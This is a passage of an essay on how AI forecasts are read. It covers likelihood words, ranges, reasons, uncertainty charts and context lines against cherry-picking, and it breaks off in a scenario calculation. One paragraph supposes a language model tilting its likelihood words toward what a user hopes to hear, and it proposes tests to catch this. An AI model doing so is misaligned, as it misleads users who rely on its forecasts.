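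Numerical probabilities also direct attention to one outcome. In another of the experiments, 802 people each read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about global warming of 3°C and estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 for "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Most readers of the numerical version thought it drew attention to the possibility that warming would reach 3°C. For the version in which warming was likely *not* to reach 3°C, the average was 40, no better than for "unlikely".

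The choice of phrase had no significant effect on how concerned these 802 people were about the projection. In a further experiment, its effect on perceived agreement was smaller or absent when the projected change was larger than people expected. But Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which the phrase did affect behaviour. People were less likely to evacuate an area when a landslide there was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability".

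Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive phrases such as "a small probability" for unlikely but serious climate risks. Such phrases suit someone who wants people to prepare for a flood, but they are not neutral. For example, the AI's forecast gives a 7% chance that colds halve by 2040. A critic of the donors trying to end respiratory infections can report this as "success is very unlikely", while a supporter can report it as "a small chance of success". Both phrases describe 7% accurately, and neither person has to leave out any part of the forecast.

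Likelihood words can also sound like advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the reverse. An AI system meant to inform a council without telling it how to vote therefore has good reason to prefer numbers. It could also state both sides, as in "a 7% chance that colds halve by 2040 and a 93% chance that they do not", so that the wording doesn't favor either outcome. This makes the sentence longer, and someone can still quote only half of it.

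### The case for words

Defenders of likelihood words usually argue that they are easier to use and more honest about imprecision. According to Budescu, people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural and don't suggest false precision. But this is mainly a preference of people giving the information, while those receiving it tend to prefer numbers. Ease also matters less for an AI forecaster, which has usually produced a number already.

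Replacing numbers with defined words would not obviously help readers who are bad at maths, although some organisations also worry that these readers will not understand numerical probabilities. In the NATO experiment, people with weaker number skills did worse with the scale in general. Probability words are no clearer in medicine, where people often see them. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that "very likely" meant 84% on average, but that interpretations varied widely between and within studies.

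The IPCC had a better reason for choosing words. Its authors often disagree about a probability, and some of the events are hard to define precisely, so a word gives them wording they can all accept. Budescu and colleagues reply that readers probably disagree about the word more than the authors disagree about the event. One sentence in their experiment stated that the Northern Hemisphere was very likely warmer in the late twentieth century than in any other 50-year period of the past 500 years. It is hard to believe that the authors meant less than 70%, but a quarter of participants read "very likely" that way.

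Vague words are also a poor way to tell readers that a forecast is imprecise. Readers tend to settle on their own interpretation and assume that everyone else shares it, so two people can come away with quite different beliefs and both think the forecast was clear. A range would at least show them the same uncertainty, although ranges have problems too.

False precision is a more serious worry. "55%" may suggest that an AI system can tell a 55% chance from a 54% one, which it almost certainly cannot for a question about rent caps. Rounding can solve part of this problem. "About 55%" implies less precision than "54.7%" and still shows the difference between 55% with the cap and 40% without it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* adds that the numbers people attach to their own judgments are often overconfident. This objection applies less to the best AI forecasters, whose probabilities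 are now fairly well calibrated.

If developers want words as well, they need to make sure the system uses them consistently. Language models learn likelihood words from text by people who disagree about what the words mean, so a model might call a 30% chance "unlikely" in one answer and "a real possibility" in another, perhaps depending on what the user seems to hope for. Developers can test for this by asking a model many questions, each worded with several different slants, and checking whether the words it gives always match the same range of numbers. They can also avoid the problem by having the model produce only the number and ordinary software add the word from a fixed scale, so that a landlord and a tenant who ask about the same 30% chance get the same word.

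## Single probabilities, ranges and the reasons given with them

Readers have less room to interpret a number than a likelihood word, but they can't tell from the number alone whether it is high or low, or how firmly the evidence supports it. Forecasters therefore often add a range or a list of reasons, and a reader who hopes for one answer can pick out the part of either that supports it.

### What a single number leaves open

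The rent-cap forecast gives a 46% chance that home building falls overall, which is the same as a 54% chance that it does not. A headline writer must choose which outcome to name. Naming an outcome draws attention to it, so "a 46% chance of a fall" is likely to sound more worrying than "a 54% chance of no fall".

However, readers may not like forecasts that state both sides. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) describes five focus groups that discussed statements about food safety. One version gave about an 80% chance that the most exposed consumers were within a safe limit, and another gave about a 20% chance that they exceeded it. The 80% version barely changed people's view of the risk. The 20% version made them reconsider, and some decided the risk was higher while others decided it was lower. No group had a majority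 who preferred statements that combined both framings. This is weak evidence against giving both figures, since only 39 people took part and people can learn more from a format they dislike.

Readers also need something to compare a probability with. *The Influence of Reasons on Interpretations of Probability Forecasts* (Flugstad and Windschitl, 2003) describes an earlier experiment in which people read that 12% of women had a certain disease. Women seemed more vulnerable to them when the rate for men was 4% than when it was 20%. In another experiment, people who imagined a 60% chance of developing a disorder were less disturbed than people who imagined a 30% chance, because the first group believed their risk was below average and the second believed theirs was above average. Someone who wants the 55% chance of a fall in building to look alarming can therefore set it beside a low figure,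 and an opponent can set it beside a high one from another city. Always showing the 40% chance without the cap at least gives voters the comparison they need.

Someone quoting a 55% forecast can also turn it into a bound, either "more than 50%" or "less than 60%". In experiments that Hart and colleagues review, "more than" drew attention to the event happening and "less than" to it not happening, although most people guessed a probability close to the stated bound. Two readers could guess nearly the right number and still get opposite impressions of the forecast.

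### Where the truth lies within a range

Suppose the AI system also forecasts whether home building will fall by at least a quarter if the council adopts the cap. Few cities have tried such a cap, so the system gives a range of 10% to 50%. Readers can't tell from this which part of the range is most plausible, though giving a range seems more honest than giving a single number.

Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, tested whether people interpret ambiguous numerical ranges to suit themselves. In two studies, on topics including climate change and American gun laws, people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought more likely. Someone who doubts that the planet is warming could, for example, treat the low end of a projected rise as the likely one. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for skill with numbers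 and for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It weakened when they made the correct interpretation clear. According to Hart and colleagues, Dieckmann's team did this with a graph of the distribution, which in one instance eliminated the effect, although some people still thought the extreme values were the most likely.

Prior beliefs may explain part of this, as in other experiments on political topics. Hart and colleagues also point out that hardly any studies of this kind measure what people take the forecast to mean, rather than what they think after reading it. But people's worldviews had not changed when they saw the correct interpretation, so the improvement suggests that much of the disagreement came from the format.

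A simple calculation shows how large the disagreement could be. Suppose a tenant who supports the cap thinks 10% is the most plausible value in the range, with plausibility falling in a straight line to zero at 50%. A landlord who opposes the cap assumes the reverse. Each belief is a triangular distribution, whose average is the sum of its lowest, highest and most plausible values, divided by three.

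| Reader's assumption | Average probability |
|---|---|
| 10% is the most plausible value | (10 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 23.3% |
| All values are equally plausible | 30% |
| 50% is the most plausible value | (10 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 36.7% |

The tenant and the landlord end up 13.3 percentage points apart, although neither has misread a number. With triangles like these, the gap is always a third of the width of the range, so a range of 20% to 40% would leave them 6.7 points apart. Readers who adopt whichever end of the original range they prefer would be 40 points apart.

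### Adding a best estimate

Now suppose the system writes "25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 50%". If the tenant and the landlord both accept 25% as the most plausible value, both get an average of (10 + 50 + 25) / 3 = 28.3%, and the gap disappears. If each moves halfway from their preferred end towards 25%, their averages are 25.8% and 32.5%, which halves the gap.

The 28.3% is slightly higher than the system's own figure because "best estimate" is ambiguous. It can mean the most plausible value in the range or the probability the system would give if it had to choose one number. The wording "The overall chance is 25%" avoids this ambiguity.

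There is some evidence that a best estimate and a confidence level help readers interpret a range. In an earlier study by Dieckmann's team, summarised by Hart and colleagues, people saw ranges without any explanation. Most thought either that all the values were equally likely or that the middle ones were likelier, but 8% to 12% thought the truth probably lay towards the ends. Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less likely to think that all the values were equally likely or that the ends were likelier.

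Kuhn (1997), in *Interpreting Uncertainty*, studied how people's attitudes to the environment affected their view of environmental risks. Hart and colleagues report that these attitudes predicted how serious a risk seemed when the description gave one figure without mentioning uncertainty, and when it attributed the two ends of a range to sources with opposite biases. The attitudes were less predictive when the description gave a best estimate with a range around it. The average perceived risk hardly differed between the formats, so comparing only averages would have missed this. The result suggests that a best estimate with a range might leave less room for motivated reading than a single number does. It also suggests that a website showing one AI system's 10% beside another's 50% encourages readers to choose the figure that fits their existing views.

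Not everyone accepts a best estimate, however. In an experiment by Johnson and Slovic, people read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give one person in a million cancer, but that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of such research. They may have felt it was safer to assume the worst about a poison, and a landlord worried about an investment might treat a forecast the same way.

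Some people object that a range of probabilities for a single event makes no sense. They argue that a system giving equal weight to estimates of 10% and 50% should just say 30%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the opposing tradition, which goes back at least to George Boole's complaint in 1854 that the strength of an expectation has no exact numerical measure. On this view, weak evidence may not justify any one number, or even any particular weights for averaging several. The dispute matters less if a forecast includes both a range and an overall figure. The range shows readers roughly how far the forecast might move as evidence comes in, and a bank or a builder can use the overall figure in a calculation.

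The overall figure also makes it possible to hold the forecaster to account. If building does fall by a quarter, the system's owner can use the 50% end of the range to claim a Brier score of 0.25, while a critic can use the 10% end to calculate 0.81. If building doesn't fall by that much, the owner can use the 10% end to claim 0.01. The forecaster can prevent this only by stating in advance which number will be scored.

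### Trust in figures that come with a range

Many experts fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. Some read only a figure, such as a fall of 116,000 in British unemployment. Others also read a range, such as 17,000 to 215,000, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations. When the researchers added a range to the unemployment rate in a real article on the BBC News website, the 1,531 readers who answered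 their questions showed no significant loss of trust in the number or its source.

The third experiment gives another reason to include a best estimate. People who read "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range, but those who read only "between 17,000 and 215,000" trusted it less.

People noticed that there was a range but paid little attention to its size. In the second experiment, doubling the width of the range did not make the number seem significantly more uncertain. A reader might therefore take much the same message from "20% to 30%" as from "10% to 50%" unless told that the second range is unusually wide.

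One experiment concerned migration, which divides opinion in Britain. People with negative attitudes to immigration started with less trust in the official figure, but adding a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. This doesn't contradict Dieckmann and colleagues' result, because two people can trust a range equally and still disagree about where in it the truth lies. All these figures described the present, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 experiments and found mixed evidence on whether uncertainty helps or harms. On the whole, the fear of losing trust still seems a poor reason to leave out a range.

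### Blame after a miss

Once people know what happened, a range can help the forecaster's reputation. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, gave people mock intelligence reports, some with a single probability and some with a range. Hart and colleagues report that the two formats seemed about equally credible, except in hindsight, when the source that had given a range seemed more credible. Companies that sell AI forecasts therefore have an incentive to widen their ranges, which could protect them, even though wider ranges make it easier for readers to believe what they like.

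How much people blame a forecaster for a single probability depends partly on what advice they think they heard. In two experiments, Collins and Mandel asked 258 and then another 601 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. Some participants read that a large rise was "unlikely" or had about a 20% chance (25% in the second experiment). Others read that it was "likely" or had a 70% or 75% chance. All then learned how the stock had done.

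If the stock rose, the adviser who had given a low numerical probability kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely", but if it did not rise, that adviser earned less. This is probably because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, whereas a 20% chance of a large gain might be a reason to buy. For high-probability forecasts, using a number instead of words made no significant difference.

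The outcome mattered far more than the format. People found the adviser much more credible when the likelier outcome had occurred, although one outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's calibration. The second experiment can't show whether people forgive a less confident forecaster, because every number that missed did so by 75 points. If home building falls despite the overall forecast of 46%, the mayor's opponents can say that the AI got it wrong. The owner could prepare for this by publishing the system's calibration record beside the forecast.

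### How reasons change the feel of a number

AI forecasts usually come with reasons, and reasons can change how people feel about a probability without changing the probability they remember. Flugstad and Windschitl asked 126 students to imagine needing surgery on a duct near the gall bladder. A doctor listed five factors that affected the operation, such as blood pressure and the position of the stomach. Four of the five were good news for half the students, and four were bad news for the other half. The doctor then said that, given all these factors, the chance of failure was 10% or 20%. The students rated their optimism from 1 to 9.

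| Doctor's reasons | Average optimism, 10% chance of failure | Average optimism, 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly good news | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Mostly bad news | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The choice of reasons had more than twice the effect of doubling the risk (0.81 standard deviations against 0.34). Students with a 20% chance of failure and good reasons were more optimistic than students with a 10% chance and bad reasons, although that difference could be due to luck.

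In a second experiment, the chance of failure was always 15%, and some of the 240 students also learned whether their chances were better or worse than most patients'. The reasons still affected the students' optimism. Afterwards, 98% of the students recalled the 15% figure.

The number of reasons can also affect how optimistic people are. In a third experiment, 241 students read that the operation had a 30% chance of failing. Those who read about three possible complications were less optimistic than those who read about one, even though the total risk was the same. But they were not significantly more worried, and were no more interested in an inconvenient alternative to surgery.

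Flugstad and Windschitl think that the students accepted the doctor's number and used the reasons to decide how to feel about it. Some students may instead have adjusted the number, thinking that good blood flow must make the risk lower than 15%, which would be a mistake because the doctor had already taken blood flow into account. This mistake was easier to make in the second experiment, which left out the doctor's words "given all these factors", but the effect was just as large in the first, which included them. A note saying that a forecast already reflects the reasons listed with it is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent the effect.

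These students read reasons from a doctor rather than an AI system, and the researchers chose which reasons they saw. Two people reading the same ten pages of AI reasoning can dwell on different arguments, such as a landlord on those that building will fall and a tenant on those that it won't. If reasons that researchers pick can change how a number feels, reasons that readers pick themselves probably can too. An AI system can also easily list a dozen separate ways building might fall, and the third experiment suggests that a longer list would make the same 55% feel more threatening.

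Flugstad and Windschitl also warn against one-sided reasons, because they repeat information already in the number. Alexander's report of the forecast about colds has this problem. The chance is only 7%, and all the reasons he mentions explain why it is so low, so a reader may conclude that success is practically impossible. Giving equal numbers of reasons for and against would create the opposite problem by making a 7% chance look close to even. It may be better to have the system explain why its number is not lower and why it is not higher. For colds, the explanation could be that the chance is above zero because donors are paying for a serious attempt, and far below 50% because more than 200 viruses cause colds.

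Leaving out the reasons would remove the problem, but decision makers need them, as de Neufville argues. A range may help here too. In the mock intelligence reports used by Dieckmann and colleagues, adding a narrative of the evidence made the threat seem greater. Hart and colleagues report that the narrative had a large effect beside a single probability and a smaller one beside a range.

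## Charts that show uncertainty and charts that show omitted context

A range of outcomes lets readers decide for themselves which part of it is likely. Dieckmann and colleagues found that a chart can leave them less room to do this. A chart that everyone understands can still mislead if it omits a comparison that readers need, and showing uncertainty does little to prevent this. A newer kind of chart adds the missing comparison automatically, but researchers have tested it only on past data.

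### Bands, cones and fans

Suppose the city issued permits for 1,000 new homes in 2026, and the AI system forecasts how many homes would get permits in 2028 if the council adopted the rent cap. Its middle estimate is 980. It gives a 50% chance of a number between 870 and 1,090, and a 95% chance of one between 670 and 1,290. A full list of possible outcomes and their chances is called a distribution.

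The simplest chart of a distribution over time has a line for the middle estimate and a shaded band around it for the 95% interval. A fan chart adds narrower bands inside it, usually in darker shades, so the most likely values stand out. Central banks made fan charts famous with their inflation forecasts, although some now prefer scenarios.

The hurricane cone is a similar band on a map. The US National Hurricane Center uses it to show where the centre of a storm may go over the next few days. Traditionally, the cone has contained the centre about two thirds of the time. It widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead, but people often think that the storm is growing. The centre can also leave the cone, and strong winds can reach far beyond the centre, but people may think that places outside the cone are safe.

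Bands can also give a false impression of where most of the forecasts lie. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, showed 440 Americans sets of long-term temperature forecasts. Some people saw a 95% band, some saw a 95% band with a 50% band inside it, and others saw 9 or 22 separate lines, each for one climate model. The forecasts in a set were mostly near the middle, as in a bell curve, or evenly spread, or in two clusters. People who saw bands were more likely to think the forecasts followed a bell curve when they did not, especially if they saw the double band, which is a basic fan chart. When the forecasts were evenly spread, the estimated chance that people recognised this was 64 percentage points higher with 22 lines than with the double band.

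This probably exaggerates the advantage of lines. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, the answer options were also pictures made of lines, so participants who had seen lines could look for the best match. Bands did worse even when the forecasts followed a bell curve, which suggests that the answer options favoured lines.

The problem still applies to AI forecasts. If half the AI systems in a group predict about 800 new homes and the other half predict about 1,150, a band around the average makes 975 look like the most likely number, although none of the systems predicts it.

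Readers also tend to treat the edge of a band as a limit. Zou and colleagues asked people which of two high temperatures was a realistic maximum, and those who saw bands chose the lower one more often than those who saw lines. A supporter of the rent cap could point to the bottom of the building band and say that the AI has ruled out fewer than 670 homes, although the AI gives that outcome a chance of about 2.5%. Most readers probably don't see the edge as absolute, though. In research on hurricane charts that Zou and colleagues cite, the edge strongly influenced people, but they still thought that the likelihood changed gradually on both sides of it.

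The percentage label on an uncertainty band affects readers less than it should. In the last of three experiments in *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed 800 people the same forecast of COVID-19 deaths and changed only the coverage percentage on the band's label.

| Label on the band | Average trust, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 51 |
| 50% | 53 |
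| 95% | 70 |
| 99% | 67 |

People trusted the forecast more when the label was 95% than when it was 25%, but they hardly distinguished between 25% and 50%. A publisher could therefore make the building forecast look precise by showing only a 25% band, from about 930 to 1,030 homes. The label would be accurate, but many readers would not realise that the actual number of homes will probably fall outside the band.

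### Dots and animated outcomes

A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as stacks of dots, each standing for the same probability. If there are 20 dots, each stands for 5%. In a dotplot of the building forecast, 11 dots would be below 1,000 homes and 9 above, so a reader could count the dots to find the 55% chance of a fall. In a dotplot of the forecast without the cap, 8 dots would be below 1,000.

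*Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes quantile dotplots as among the most consistently successful charts of uncertainty. In experiments it reviews, people made better decisions under risk with dotplots than with intervals, smooth probability curves or written descriptions. One likely reason is that many people find counts easier to use than percentages. In one study the paper describes, 79% of gynaecologists gave a wrong answer about a patient's chance of having breast cancer when the information was in percentages. After training in converting percentages to counts, 87% gave the right answer.

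A dotplot can also appear beside a statement of how confident the forecaster is in it. Padilla and colleagues asked people to decide when to spend an aid budget on protecting alpacas in Peru from cold nights. People were more cautious when the dots were more spread out, and also when the forecaster was less confident. They seem to have used both kinds of information, so showing both would help with a forecast about a new policy that few cities have tried.

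Dotplots also have drawbacks. A reader could mistake the 20 dots for 20 past years or 20 other cities, and a plot with so few dots cannot show a 1% chance. Readers can also understand the dots and still not believe what they show, as Strueder and colleagues found with their similar chart of 100 small figures.

Hypothetical outcome plots are animations that show one possible result at a time. Each frame is a random draw from the distribution, so likely results appear more often. Viewers can sense the uncertainty without knowing any statistics, and in some experiments these animations, like dotplots, worked better than other ways of showing a distribution.

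People may stop watching an animation too soon. If the chance of a fall in construction is 55%, about 41% of people who watch only five frames will see a fall in fewer than half of them. Animations are also easy to cherry-pick, because a screenshot shows only one outcome. The landlords' association could post a frame in which construction collapses, and the tenants' union could post one in which it booms.

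### How many forecasts to show together

Charts can also show several forecasts as separate lines, so that readers can see how much the forecasts differ. Padilla and Fygenson's team tested this with real forecasts of US COVID-19 deaths in November 2021. Across two experiments, about 500 people each saw 16 charts, each showing a 95% band, a single median forecast or between 2 and 15 separate forecasts. For each chart, they rated their trust in it and predicted whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

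In the first experiment, trust increased with the number of separate forecasts and levelled off at six to nine. But people trusted the band most, about 10 points out of 100 more than the single median line and about 36 points more than a chart with two forecasts. Deaths fell by 32% over the two weeks, and people were less likely to predict correctly from the band than from most of the other charts. In the second experiment, the researchers scored predictions from −1 for a fall to 1 for a rise, leaving out people who were unsure. The average was 0.75 to 0.88 points closer to a fall for charts with five or more forecasts than for the band.

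Padilla and colleagues conclude that showing six to nine forecasts offers a good balance between trust and accuracy. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than it appears, because every prediction in their two experiments concerned the same two weeks. If deaths had risen, the charts that encouraged people to predict a fall would have seemed less accurate. The best number of forecasts may also depend on how close together the lines are. When the forecasts covered a narrower range, fewer than 40% of people could count 15 lines correctly, even when answers that were off by one counted as correct.

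The choice of forecasts also affects what people predict. Adding a worst-case forecast to the chart moved the average prediction from −0.22 to −0.05, so people were less likely to expect the fall that happened. Someone who wants readers to worry about building could therefore add one very pessimistic forecast, and every line on the chart would still be genuine.

Some readers choose one forecast from a chart that shows several. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 500 people, who predicted hypothetical events from charts of two or four forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts, but others picked one and ignored the rest. A landlord and a tenant looking at the same four AI forecasts could each rely on a different one.

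Combining some of the lines may help. In *Striking a Balance*, Zou, Wu and colleagues tested three charts that partly combined the forecasts. One improved people's predictions of trends, but none did best on all 14 measures.

Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, showed 2,549 people the same data on deaths in 34 designs. Charts of the running total gave people a more stable impression of the risk than charts of weekly deaths. A running total of building permits could be badly misleading, though, because it keeps rising even when the city issues fewer permits each year.

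Almost all these experiments measured comprehension, trust or task performance among people with no stake in a particular answer. Zou and colleagues adjusted their climate chart results for people's beliefs about climate change, but did not test whether any chart brought believers and doubters closer together. Dieckmann and colleagues' work on ranges is still the best evidence that a chart of a distribution can reduce motivated reading.

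The COVID-19 experiments offer a hint of selective reading. About 17% of people said they used their background knowledge to judge the charts, often by trusting forecasts that matched what they already expected. One person who expected deaths to rise over the holidays distrusted any forecast that they would fall. That person was presumably relying on a prior belief rather than a wish, since few people would want deaths to rise.

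### Honest charts in misleading posts

Most of the misleading charts that people shared during the COVID-19 pandemic did not rely on visual tricks, such as an axis that starts well above zero and makes a small change look large. Advice on misleading charts often concentrates on such tricks. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) classified 9,958 Twitter posts from 2020 and 2021 that contained charts about COVID-19.

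| | Posts against public health measures | Posts for them | Neutral posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of posts | 954 | 517 | 8,419 |
| Chart broke a common design rule | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| Chart was a screenshot from a reputable source | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Post cherry-picked data | 40% | 28% | – |
| Post had any error of reasoning | 95% | 62% | – |

A further 68 posts promoted alternative treatments, and 75% of them cherry-picked data. Posts with reasoning errors were no more likely than other posts to break design rules. The problem was usually what people chose to show or what they concluded from it. For example, one post argued that vaccination had failed in the United States by comparing cases in the summers of 2020 and 2021, but left out the large drop in cases in the spring of 2021.

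The figures for errors of reasoning depend on debatable judgments. The researchers counted setting an arbitrary threshold for how serious the pandemic was as an error, and 47% of the posts against public health measures did this. But how many deaths should count as serious is partly a question of values. In addition, a single researcher classified the whole sample. The finding about design rules is less open to dispute, since a shortened axis is fairly easy to identify.

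Many of the screenshots came from websites that let visitors choose which countries and dates to plot. A visitor can pick two countries that suit an argument, and the chart will still look like the work of a respected institution. *Yeah, this graph doesn't show that* (Lisnic, Lex and Kogan, 2024) describes a user who compared deaths in Britain, which locked down, with deaths in Sweden, which mostly did not, to argue that lockdowns were useless. Another user replied with a similar chart comparing Sweden with Norway and Finland, where the pandemic had been much milder. Such corrections were quite common. Misleading posts attracted about 60% more replies than accurate ones, and some replies pointed out what was missing. But a saved or shared copy of the original chart would not include the reply.

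### Putting the missing lines back

The website could instead have added Norway and Finland to the chart as soon as someone selected Sweden. Lisnic, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Visualization Guardrails*, built a website that did this and tested it in three experiments. They call such additions guardrails. They compared four kinds:

- context lines, which are individual series drawn in the main chart in the same style as the selected data;
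- a summary in the main chart, with a line for the average and a shaded area for the middle half of the data;
- a side panel with a miniature chart of every available series;
- a side panel that summarised all the data as a strip of small marks.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked 130 people to cherry-pick. Each person made four charts with captions, two as a public health official promoting a policy that had not worked well and two as a financial adviser promoting poor investments. Two of the four charts had one of the additions.

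The miniature charts made cherry-picking easier because people could see at a glance which series suited their argument. They needed 21 clicks on average, compared with 32 without any addition, and finished in 106 seconds instead of 143. Additions inside the main chart were more of an obstacle. People found the task more mentally demanding with the summary, and those with context lines were the most likely to call it "much more difficult", although opinions were divided. Two people refused to do the task. Others argued something else, for example that infections under their policy had peaked early but had also fallen quickly.

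The researchers then showed the usable charts to 160 other people. For each of five charts, people decided how much of an imaginary $100 to spend on health insurance for a trip to an infected area, or to put into the recommended investment. In one of the two health scenarios, people spent an average of $45 on insurance when the chart had no addition and $63 when it had context lines. The miniature charts raised the average to $56. The summary in the main chart raised it to $55, but that difference could be due to chance. The additions had no significant effect in the other three scenarios. At the end, 38% of people said they had not noticed the additions, and another 23% had noticed them but not understood them.

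Captions could have hidden some of the effect, and some charts were more misleading than others, so for the final experiment the researchers removed the captions and controlled what each chart left out. They showed 675 people one chart each and asked whether it supported the claim that a particular stock had given the highest return. Some charts showed all five stocks, and the claim was true. Others left out the best stock or the best two, which made the claim false.

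Context lines made people much more sceptical of both kinds of false claim and had no effect on the true one. The miniature charts and the summary in the main chart helped only when the best two stocks were missing, and even then much less than context lines did. The strip of marks made almost no difference.

People often ignored the summary or failed to use it. When the best two stocks were missing, the claim was about a stock that had done worse than average. Of the 15 people who saw the summary and correctly rejected the claim, 13 mentioned the average line. Of the 31 who accepted the claim, only 9 mentioned the line, and none of them used it in their reasoning. The summary was also limited in what it could show. When only the best stock was missing, the claim was about the second best, and an average line cannot show that another stock did better. Context lines can show people a better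 stock directly.

### Choosing the context lines

A website with data on 200 countries cannot show all of them, so it needs a rule for choosing which to show. In *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations*, Nadib, Kogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 500 people to compare five rules, each adding five lines to a chart. The table applies the rules to a chart of building permits in the city that may cap rents.

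| Rule | Lines on the building chart |
|---|---|
| Random | Five cities chosen at random |
| Percentile lines | The levels that 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of cities are below at each date |
| Percentile examples | The real city closest to each of those levels |
| Cluster examples | A typical city from each of five groups with similar histories |
| Similar items | Five cities of a similar size and type |

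Participants saw charts of COVID-19 cases or stock prices with exaggerated captions. One caption described a stock as "one of the best investments" when about two thirds of the others had done better. Each person saw one chart without context lines and two with different kinds of context lines. They rated each chart from 1 to 7 on how trustworthy it was and on whether it gave enough context. They also guessed where the country or stock ranked among all the others, from 0 to 100.

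Context lines raised ratings for context by about 1.5 points and for trust by about half a point. They also brought people's guesses about rank closer to the truth, by 5.3 points for COVID-19 and 3.25 points for stocks. The percentile and cluster rules improved these guesses most reliably. Random lines helped less, and similar items did not reliably help. For COVID-19, people who saw similar countries guessed less accurately than those who saw no context lines. If a country's neighbours all did badly, for example, a mediocre result looks good beside them.

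People trusted the charts more when the captions were exaggerated. This may not be a problem, because the question was about the chart rather than the caption, and a chart with more context arguably deserves more trust. The result doesn't conflict with that of Lisnic and colleagues, who had asked whether people believed the claim. It is more troubling that random lines increased trust about as much as carefully chosen ones. People seem to trust a chart more for having context without checking whether the context is any good, so a publisher could make a misleading forecast more credible by surrounding it with almost any grey lines.

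Letting readers choose the comparison would probably not solve this. When Nadib and colleagues asked people which chart was most useful, their preferences did not depend on whether they were judging a country against its peers or against the whole world. Some liked tidy charts, and some chose the chart in which the country or stock looked the way they expected. Castagnetti and Schmacker's participants likewise chose feedback that made bad news less obvious. It seems safer for the website to choose the comparison by a fixed rule and explain it to readers.

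### From past data to forecasts

All the context-line experiments used past data, where an omitted line, such as Norway's in a chart of deaths, is a fact that anyone can look up. But if someone quotes only the 55% chance that building falls with the rent cap, the most important omission is another forecast, the 40% chance that it falls without the cap. A website could add that forecast whenever anyone selects the one with the cap.

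How to draw this comparison is less obvious. The middle estimates for 2028 are 980 homes with the cap and, say, 1,040 without it. Two plain lines would show the difference but hide the uncertainty. Two 95% bands would overlap almost completely, and readers might conclude that the cap makes no difference. Two dotplots on the same scale, one above the other, might work better, because readers could see that 11 dots are below 1,000 homes with the cap and 8 without it. Both dotplots would have the same visual style, which seems to be why context lines worked. Nobody appears to have tested this design.

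Many forecasts have no condition, so they need some other context. A chart can show how often similar events have happened before, such as how often building has fallen over two years in other cities. Nadib and colleagues' results suggest choosing cities that represent the full range, since a handful of similar ones might all be booming. A chart can also show other forecasts of the same event. For example, a chart of FutureSearch's 7% chance that colds halve by 2040 could include the similarly low figures from Preseen and the human superforecaster. Someone who found a system that gave 30% would then struggle to present that figure as typical of AI forecasters.

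Adding context lines to a forecast chart could also lead readers to mistake them for alternative forecasts. Lisnic and colleagues point out that several lines on a chart of snowfall could be different forecasts for this winter or records of past winters. Different forecasts would show what might happen, while past records would show whether the forecast is unusual. A reader who sees grey lines for five other cities beside a building forecast could think they are five possible futures for their own city. Each line therefore needs a label on the chart itself, so that a screenshot will include it.

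It is also uncertain how well context lines would work on readers with a stake in the issue. Lisnic and colleagues hid the names of the countries and stocks so that people's existing opinions would not affect the results. A landlord who opposes the cap might notice the forecast for no cap and dismiss it anyway. In the first experiment, though, the researchers told people to mislead others, and some of them switched to another feature of the chart. Campaigners would probably do the same, but the 40% would still be clearly visible on the chart.

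## Scenarios and how they come to be read as predictions

A scenario describes one course of events that could lead to an outcome, such as developers leaving a city after its council caps rents. A chart of how many homes the city is likely to build doesn't show this. Planners usually write several scenarios together. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines scenarios as plausible alternative descriptions of the future, each based on a coherent set of assumptions. Many sets don't include probabilities, so readers have to judge how likely each scenario is, and they often take one for a prediction.

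### Why a detailed story seems likely

Suppose the council has adopted the rent cap and the AI system writes a scenario with five steps. A large developer cancels a project, smaller developers do the same, building workers move to other cities, construction costs rise, and the city issues fewer permits in 2028 than in 2026. Each step has an 80% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole scenario is

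0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

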